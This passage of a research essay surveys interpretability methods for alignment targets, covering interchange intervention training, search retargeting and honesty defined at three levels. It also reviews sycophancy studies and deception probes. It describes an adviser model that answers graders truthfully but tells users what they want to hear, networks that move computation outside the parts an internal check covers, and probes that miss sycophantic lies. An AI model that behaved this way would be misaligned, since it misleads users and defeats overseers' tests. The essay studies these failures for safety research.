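The update did not change the two weights of 0.05, so each unit still depends slightly on the other input. The training only requires the right outputs after swaps, so the network can compute a variable in any way and encode it in any form within the assigned part.

If the error reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof covers algorithms with one intermediate variable, so researchers who want several variables train each one separately. Geiger and colleagues do not expect the error to reach zero in practice.

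### What the training achieved

In one experiment, an image classifier was given a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three it had to identify (0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, 7 to 9 bottom right). Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training grids, such as a 2 at the top right, but they did in the test grids.

| Training | Correct on test grids | IIA on test grids |
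|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus grids made by swapping pictures | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The method worked only with swaps between positions, such as moving the network's state for a 2 at the bottom left into the place for the top right. Swapping the pictures themselves worked almost as well, so most of the improvement probably came from new combinations of digits and positions rather than from changing internal states. The network in the last row had an IIA of 99.5% on the training grids, so training can produce a structure that holds only for familiar inputs.

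Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When they added training examples made by swapping phrases, BERT answered almost perfectly, but its IIA was very low. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the variable was assigned to layer 6 or later. The two versions gave nearly the same answers but had different internal structures. The low IIA shows only that the first version did not store the variable in the chosen place, and the variable could have been elsewhere.

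*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can depend on where in the network the variables are assigned.

### Transformers with known circuits

Interchange intervention training never swaps the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can take over some of the work. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three units, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the assigned unit holds 3x, the other two each hold x, and the output is

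(assigned unit) + 2 + (second unit) − (third unit).

The last two terms cancel, so the answers are right, and swapping the assigned unit's value also has the predicted effect. But when x is 1, replacing the second unit's value with 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, even though the algorithm gives that unit no role.

Gupta and colleagues therefore developed a strict version that also swaps unassigned parts, one at a time, and penalises the network if its answer then differs from the correct answer for the base input. When they compared the two versions on the same tasks, some parts outside the circuit had large effects under the original method but little effect under the strict one. The strict penalty covers only inputs from the task, so an unassigned part could still become active on unusual inputs.

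Gupta and colleagues used the strict version to build 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these, 85 follow short programs and one follows a simplified form of the indirect object circuit. Tracr can turn such programs directly into transformers, but most of the resulting weights are zero. The trained versions have weights much more like those of ordinary networks, which makes them useful for testing circuit-finding methods against a known circuit. Tests on 16 of the program-based models and the indirect object model showed a clear difference between two methods that had been hard to rank in an earlier comparison.

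The strict method can fail even on small programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used it to train transformers for 30 more programs and discarded 21 because the finished network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. Another failed to compile in time, which left eight.

### Uses on language models

Attempts to train a chosen structure into language models have been narrow. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trained small algorithms into GPT-2, then added noise to the model's activations to test whether it used them. Noise along the directions that encoded the answer did more damage than noise along random directions, which the paper treats as partial evidence of causal use.

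*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains language models to report values from their own activations. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model might infer the value from the text without using the activation. The method therefore replaces the value with a random one during training and requires the model to report the replacement. This is close to interchange intervention training, except that the new value does not come from another input. It is promising for honest self-reports, but the model reports a number that experimenters can set and check, which is much simpler than a judgment about a business plan.

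Other recent work on large models uses swaps to find variables rather than create them. For example, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a map while keeping the model's weights fixed.

A larger obstacle is that someone has to supply the algorithm, which *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) identifies as a basic assumption of interchange intervention training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) searches for variables without this assumption and does about as well as distributed alignment search with the same data and training budget, but finding a variable in a network is easier than building one into it.

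The algorithm does not have to specify how to compute every step. In the digit experiment, it looked up the correct label for each picture. A developer could also use labels that mark business plans as sound or unsound, without writing a formula for soundness. But this would train the assigned units to represent the labellers' judgments. If the labellers made predictable mistakes, the network could learn to represent what they would approve of, which is the variable an honesty requirement is supposed to exclude.

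### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes editing a model's goal directly. Researchers would find the model's internal concept for the intended goal and the general process it uses to search for plans, then rewire that process to search for plans that achieve the goal. This would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goal its developers meant to train into it, but developers would still have to decide which goal to choose.

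The proposal presupposes three things:

- **A reusable search process.** The model finds plans with general machinery that would also work for other goals.
- **A separable goal.** The goal is an input to that machinery, so researchers can change it and leave the rest alone.
- **A translation.** Researchers can express the intended goal in the model's own concepts.

Wentworth acknowledges any of these could fail. He expects the translation to involve writing the goal in the model's "internal concept-language", not just picking one concept from a list, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later post, adds that a model could have a concept for the goal that is too fuzzy to use as a target.

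In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that capable models will search in such a general way. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It has to start with a few good candidates, and the shortcuts that suggest them may suit only its original goal. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts help it win. Getting it to collect as many pawns as possible instead would mean replacing most of those shortcuts.

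Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a useful guide to any destination. He also thinks a model would call its search process repeatedly to solve smaller problems, so researchers would need to change only the outermost goal. Shah accepts that a model could work like this, but still expects real systems to be more specialised.

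### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this dispute. It examines a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Nobody had given the network a planning procedure or a separate model of the game.

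Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations, whether and from which direction the player will next step onto each square, and in which direction a box will next leave it. When these predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes abandons a route that turns out to be blocked. The planned routes improved when they made the player stand still for five steps.

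To test whether the network uses these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. The control edits used random directions.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
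|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network has a search process and acts on its results. The process is also reusable to some extent, since Bush and colleagues found examples of planning in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared. But the goal in all these levels was still to get boxes onto targets, so the experiments don't show that the network can reuse the process for other goals.

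The edits provide even less support for a separable goal. They changed the network's route but not its goal, and a run counted as a success only if the network still solved the level. Because the search works backward from the target squares, it might be possible to make the network treat a different square as a target, but the goal would still be to push boxes onto targets. A goal such as keeping the boxes apart might require different rules for extending and rejecting routes, which would be the kind of problem Shah describes.

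The edits were also temporary. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so their results do not show that a single edit would last.

### When the target becomes a training signal

The main objection to both approaches is that optimising an internal measure can move the computation elsewhere without changing the behaviour. There is evidence of this in small networks, where training on an internal measure has left part of the computation outside the components the measure covers while the answers stayed correct.

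The danger is again greater when a target requires an influence to be absent. If swapping the truth variable must change the verdict, the assigned part has to affect the network's answers on the training inputs, which is at least part of what the developer wants. But when the target says that swapping the variable that represents the user's hopes must leave the verdict unchanged, the network can meet it by ignoring the assigned part and storing the hopes elsewhere, where they can still affect the verdict. The strict version makes this harder, but it cannot cover every input or every combination of parts.

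Retargeting faces a similar difficulty if training continues after the edit. Wentworth expects that researchers would have to retarget the search regularly during training, before a misaligned goal could take hold. But if the old goal earned more reward than the new one, training would favour any change that let the old goal influence plans by another route. Networks can also compensate for some interventions without further training, a phenomenon called self-repair.

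A developer who trains on a mechanism-based target therefore needs a separate test for the finished network. If the training swapped one block of units, for example, the test could search the other layers for information about the user's hopes. The results should not feed back into training, because the network could then learn to pass that test too.

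## An honesty requirement stated at three levels

A developer needs an exact condition to test a finished network for honesty. The honesty requirement applies to the system's procedure, the middle of Marr's three levels. A developer could also state a requirement about the answers alone, or about one part of one network. For each version, some systems would meet it but fail the other two.

Three variables are enough to state the requirement at all three levels. T is the system's estimate of the truth, L is its estimate of what the listener wants to hear, and Y is its answer. For example, if someone asks whether a business plan is sound, T and L can each be "sound" or "unsound". A(Y) is the verdict the system asserts in Y, whatever the answer's tone or length.

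### Accuracy, dependence and location

At the computational level, the requirement is that answers be true. This fixes the correct verdict on every plan but does not restrict how the system reaches it. Testers can check whether the system meets the requirement by asking questions whose answers they know.

This is a requirement of accuracy, though, and a system can be accurate or honest without being both. A system that misreads a balance sheet and sincerely reports the result fails, while one that tells listeners what they want to hear passes as long as they want the truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, in counting a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. In one of the benchmark's datasets, a model has to report whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The 70-billion-parameter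 Llama 3.3 gave the exact reply "I do not know the answer." 190 times, and 112 of these replies were honest and 78 were lies.

At the algorithmic level, the requirement concerns what the verdict depends on. Let Y(t, l) be the answer the system gives when experimenters set T to t and L to l. The condition is

A(Y(t, l)) = A(Y(t, l′)) for all values t, l and l′.

In words, with T held fixed, changing L must not change what Y asserts, which makes L conditionally irrelevant to the verdict. By itself this is too weak. A system that calls every plan sound meets it, and so does one that always asserts the opposite of T. A stronger condition excludes both:

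A(Y(t, l)) = t for all values t and l.

This version specifies which variable determines the verdict, but not where the network stores T and L, how it computes them, or whether T is accurate. To check it, experimenters build an alignment map under rules set in advance and swap each variable's value between conversations. The check doesn't work if the network has no separate T and L, and a dishonest network can pass if a copy of L outside the map influences the verdict.

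At the implementational level, the requirement might be that the activations in layer 33 of one particular model exceed some value along a direction v whenever the model describes a plan as sound. This specifies exactly where to measure, and a tester can check it with a single weighted sum. It doesn't constrain how the rest of the network uses the result, so a model could compute it accurately and then not use it.

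This version is also the easiest to break. The direction v has no meaning in another model, and retraining can change what it encodes in the same one. Even a different layer can give the opposite result. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher for deception than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the questions about hazardous knowledge, a standard probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers higher than lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer did well.

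### Two advisers that pass the same tests

Suppose two advisers both compute T and L correctly, but the first asserts T and the second asserts L. The second treats whoever will judge its answer as the listener. In a test, that is a grader who has an answer key and wants the right answer, while in ordinary use it is the user.

| Situation | T | L | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
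| Test with a sound plan | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| Test with an unsound plan | unsound | unsound | unsound | unsound |
| Test with the unsound plan, but L taken from the test with the sound plan | unsound | sound | unsound | sound |
| Ordinary use, with an unsound plan and a hopeful user | unsound | sound | unsound | sound |

As long as the second adviser recognises the grader, no question with an answer key can tell the two advisers apart. Adding a hopeful user to the question doesn't help, because the grader still rewards the right answer. Swapping L between two ordinary tests does tell them apart, and the result correctly predicts what the second adviser will tell a hopeful user.

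The experimenters can do this only if they know which part of the network is T and which is L. To find out, they need some conversations where T and L differ. The second adviser makes these hard to produce, but one way to do it is to keep the question the same and change who will see the answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried this with two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked factual multiple-choice questions and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The mistaken belief shifted the answers about equally in both cases, although the models distinguished between the two.

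This is evidence that the second adviser does not describe these four models on factual questions. But in both conditions, Shapira and colleagues told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which weakened the usual incentive for an approval-seeking model to flatter. The result may not extend to a user who has put his savings into a business.

### Why the target cannot ban L

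Removing L from the network would avoid the problem, but the system needs L to teach and to be tactful. Without it, the system could not tell, for example, whether someone with a new diagnosis wanted the survival figures straight away or would prefer to hear about treatment first. The components that carry L may also have other uses, as the mover heads in GPT-2 medium did.

The condition therefore has to apply to the path from L to the asserted verdict, while leaving L free to influence the vocabulary, the order of the points and the tone. However, it is not always clear what an answer asserts. A list of a plan's strengths does not assert that the plan is sound when the user has asked for the best case for it, but the same list misleads a user who has asked whether the plan is sound, even if every item is true. A(Y) therefore has to include what a reasonable reader would conclude from the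 answer. Someone outside the network has to judge that, so even the algorithmic version of the requirement has a behavioural part.

A listener's claims should also affect T differently from his wishes. If a user says he has already signed three customers, that is evidence about the plan, and T should reflect it. If he only hopes customers will come, T should stay the same.

Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call sycophancy is a failure to weigh claims properly. Models also adopted a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to someone other than the user, and they did so much more often when the source seemed credible. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's. Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral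 third party.

Simply reducing deference could do harm, as the comparison between models shows. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%, and in half of these questions the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Prompts that told a model not to be sycophantic made it less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and credible sources. Shapira and colleagues also removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This left the models' other abilities largely intact but weakened their response to corrections from reliable sources.

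If a user's confident claim changes T, and the model reports the new T, the model meets the algorithmic condition. It is gullible rather than dishonest. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a further condition on how much unsupported claims can change T.

The test also misses wishful thinking, where a system's hope of pleasing the user distorts its estimate of the truth, because setting T by hand overrides any effect L has had on it. To detect wishful thinking, experimenters can change only L and let T update. If the system is honest, T should stay the same.

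### Tracing a stated opinion to the answer

Experiments on sycophancy have begun to trace these paths. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's stated belief caused it, which requires comparing the model's answers with and without the belief in the question. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) swapped a model's internal states between such pairs of runs. In a Llama model, copying the state from the run without the belief into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the opposite swap raised it to 47%.

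Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, went further and separated the user's opinion from the answer. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They also prepared a version with no user opinion, in which they swapped the letters of two options so that B became the right answer. The model's answer changed to B in both versions, but it was deferring to the user only in the first.

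They then copied the model's state at the final word from the original question into each of these runs, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer returned. With Δ as the original answer's lead over B, the measure is

(Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed).

Suppose the original answer leads by 3 points before the user gives an opinion and trails by 2 afterward. If copying a state brings the lead to 0.5, the measure is 2.5/5, or half of the effect.

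In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, copying the state before layer 17 made little difference to the run with exchanged letters. In the run with an opinion, copying the state began to matter at around layer 12. So the model encodes the opinion several layers before it selects an answer. Chen and colleagues found a small group of early attention heads that carry the opinion. Removing them eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement but barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, more heads shared this role.

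Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user disagreed in a second message, and when the user described the answer without naming it. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten stayed the same, and some of the new heads appeared to suppress the model's first answer. A target defined by the original heads would miss much of this second mechanism. The algorithmic version covers both mechanisms, as long as the tests include users' doubts as well as their opinions.

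These experiments track the opinion and the answer but do not identify a separate T. The opinion may have changed the model's estimate of the truth, or the model may have kept its estimate and asserted something else. Only the second case violates the honesty requirement, so experimenters have to find T to distinguish the two.

### Whether language models have a T

A part of a network can correlate with truth without representing it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts these criteria, and B₂ met all three in the pair-comparison circuit.

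In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models encode the truth of factual statements as a direction that a linear probe can read, which supports the information criterion. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that truth probes can fail to generalize from affirmative statements to negated ones. A probe that had found truth should classify "Paris is not in France" correctly, so these probes must have learned something else that correlated with truth in their training data. Al Zami and colleagues list other properties that probes have picked up by mistake, including how probable a text is.

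An honesty target has a related problem. Researchers label statements as true when informed people accept them, so a probe could learn to detect that acceptance instead of truth. The two would be hard to tell apart in most conversations. Acceptance by informed people would also be close to what the second adviser uses when it faces a grader.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama 3.3. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies, where the model gave one answer by itself but switched after reading that the user had a PhD and preferred a different one. On these lies, the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

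A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so some direction separates true from false or honest from dishonest across them all. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth finds a mixture of them. But the joint probe probably doesn't track T. In one of its datasets, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements are labeled as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe that tracked only truth would rank the statements in that dataset backwards.

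They also found a better way to predict how well a probe's direction will transfer to new data. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every coordinate equal weight, even those that hardly vary. Suppose one probe uses the direction (1, 0) and another uses (1, 3), and the second coordinate has a hundredth of the variance of the first. Their cosine similarity is 0.32, but it rises to 0.96 if we weight each coordinate by its variance, because the second coordinate rarely affects either probe's classification. Across pairs of datasets, a weighted measure of this kind accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing misalignment directions by cosine similarity alone.

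The evidence on use is weaker. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered factual questions, and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one domain raised this by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. So the direction that best detects falsehoods across domains is apparently not the one that controls what the model asserts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of narrower ones that affect the model's answers. Adding the same vector on every question is also a crude intervention, and swapping the value along a direction between a true and a false case would better test whether the model uses that direction as T.

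Training can also move these directions. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After the developers trained the models to be assistants, the AUROC was 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller. An implementational target written for the base model could therefore fail on the assistant made from it.

### Detecting lies with probes

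A lie detector that can recognise the gap between T and Y directly doesn't need to find T. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed using linear probes this way to detect strategic deception. Researchers usually train such probes on pairs in which a model produces the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive. The probes take little compute to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. But they can learn to recognise scenarios about deception instead of deception itself. Ying and colleagues also found that the earlier probes they tested did no better than their own on sycophantic lies.

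Training deception probes on more varied data helps in some cases. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained in the standard way were fragile in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In two of the models, probes trained on several writing styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles. This is encouraging, but a new writing style is a much smaller change than a new reason for lying.

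Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid training on labelled lies. They asked a model to play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group and took the difference. In three of the four models, this direction at the middle layer ranked the lies in Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed in the fourth. On lies about knowledge, it mostly responded to wording. Nearly all of these lies are denials, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

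They therefore built a second direction that holds the wording of the reply fixed. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They paired each question with each of two scripted denials, which gave 240 cases. The difference between the averages for the two sets of questions cannot depend on the wording of the reply, but it could depend on the topics of the questions. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third and failed in the fourth. It is closer to T than a deception direction is, since it tracks what the model knows.

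A detector that is good at ranking lies above honest answers may still catch too few lies to be useful. When Al Zami and colleagues set each of six detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, the most that any detector caught on any model was 47% of the lies. An alignment target that relied on one of these detectors at that setting could miss more than half of a model's lies.

Even these figures depend on researchers knowing which answers are lies. In 2025, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model told to lie may only be playing a part, and a false statement may be an ordinary mistake. Training models to lie doesn't solve the problem, because such models often do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying, as Cooney and colleagues found in 2026 (cited in Al Zami and colleagues).

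Liars' Bench takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This is reasonable for most models, but it would misclassify one that told everyone what they wanted to hear. If most people wanted to hear the same thing, the model's consistent answers would come from L, and researchers would record them as its beliefs. A probe trained on those labels would then learn to detect L but label it as T.

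### Beliefs and goals as the right description

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as believing that a plan is sound or wanting the user to be pleased, and not only for the concepts active in a network. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

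This distinction fits the case against banning L. Both advisers believe the user hopes to hear good news, but only the second has the goal of giving it to him. Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which one system would list another's judgments, goals and probabilities over time. Logs of the two advisers would show the same judgments about the plan and the user but different goals.

In Chalmers's view, information and use are both relevant to what a state represents. In his example, a probe could predict from the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello whether a square held a black or a white piece. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output switched from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. A similar experiment could support the claim that some direction is T, if changing that direction changed the verdict and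 everything the model infers from the verdict, such as its advice on whether to borrow money.

Chalmers admits that no broad and reliable method for thought logging exists. Probes require researchers to choose each proposition in advance, so they would miss a goal nobody had thought of. He also thinks terms like "belief" may need refining for AI systems. That matters less for an honesty target, which only requires states that play the roles of T and L, whether or not anyone calls them beliefs.

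### Several levels at once

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue against choosing a single level. They use four levels, as Marr's earlier scheme did, with basic operations between the algorithm and the network's components. Their example is recalling a fact:

1. The computational problem is to complete "France, capital, …" with "Paris".
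2. A possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, combines the scores and picks the highest.
3. The basic operation might be a memory that returns a stored value when it recognises a key.
4. MLP or attention layers might implement such a memory.

Findings at one level then limit what is plausible at the others. For example, if no part of the network could work as this kind of memory, the proposed algorithm would need revision.

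Vilas and colleagues give each level a role in safety. The computational level specifies which capacities a system should or should not have, and at the algorithmic level researchers ask whether the system uses those capacities in an acceptable way. Studying the two lower levels shows how fragile the mechanism is and how a developer could edit it. For honesty, this approach would combine questions with known answers, swaps of T and L, and a record of where both variables are in the current model, which the developer would update after each round of training. Vilas and colleagues also ask how likely a test is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. A truth probe that has never been tested on sycophantic lies would do poorly by that standard.

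Using several levels only works if researchers can tell them apart. Vilas and colleagues think they mostly can, because computer scientists already distinguish a problem from an algorithm that solves it, and engineers have their own vocabulary for a network's components. Vilas and colleagues concede that the line between an algorithm and its basic operations is less sharp.

The line between algorithm and implementation is not sharp in trained networks either. Vilas and colleagues put layers and attention heads at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the weights and hardware there, but they count an explanation as faithful only if its steps match the model's activations layer by layer, and they treat this match as an algorithmic property. The two accounts therefore classify parts of the same finding differently. In Llama, an opinion is represented several layers before the answer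 is fixed. Both accounts treat the order of these steps as part of the algorithm, but the layer numbers belong to the implementation for Vilas and colleagues and to the algorithm for Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

Some researchers suspect that large networks have no accurate description above the level of directions and simple functions of those directions, so any account that uses only a few variables will have many exceptions. Others reply that people predict animals and markets quite well with incomplete descriptions, and that safety work mainly needs to predict which unfamiliar situations are dangerous. This reply is fair for prediction in general, but it is less reassuring for a target whose exceptions might be the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

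The algorithmic version of the honesty requirement still depends on implementation, because T and L must be separable in the network. Shapira and colleagues report that the weights that support deference to users overlap considerably with those that support useful updating. Shared weights can still compute separate variables, but training might also produce a single variable for "what to say here" that mixes evidence with approval. Experimenters could not then change L while holding T fixed, so the network would neither meet the condition nor violate it. The target has to specify how to classify such a network, and counting it as failing would be safer, even if its answers have been accurate so far.
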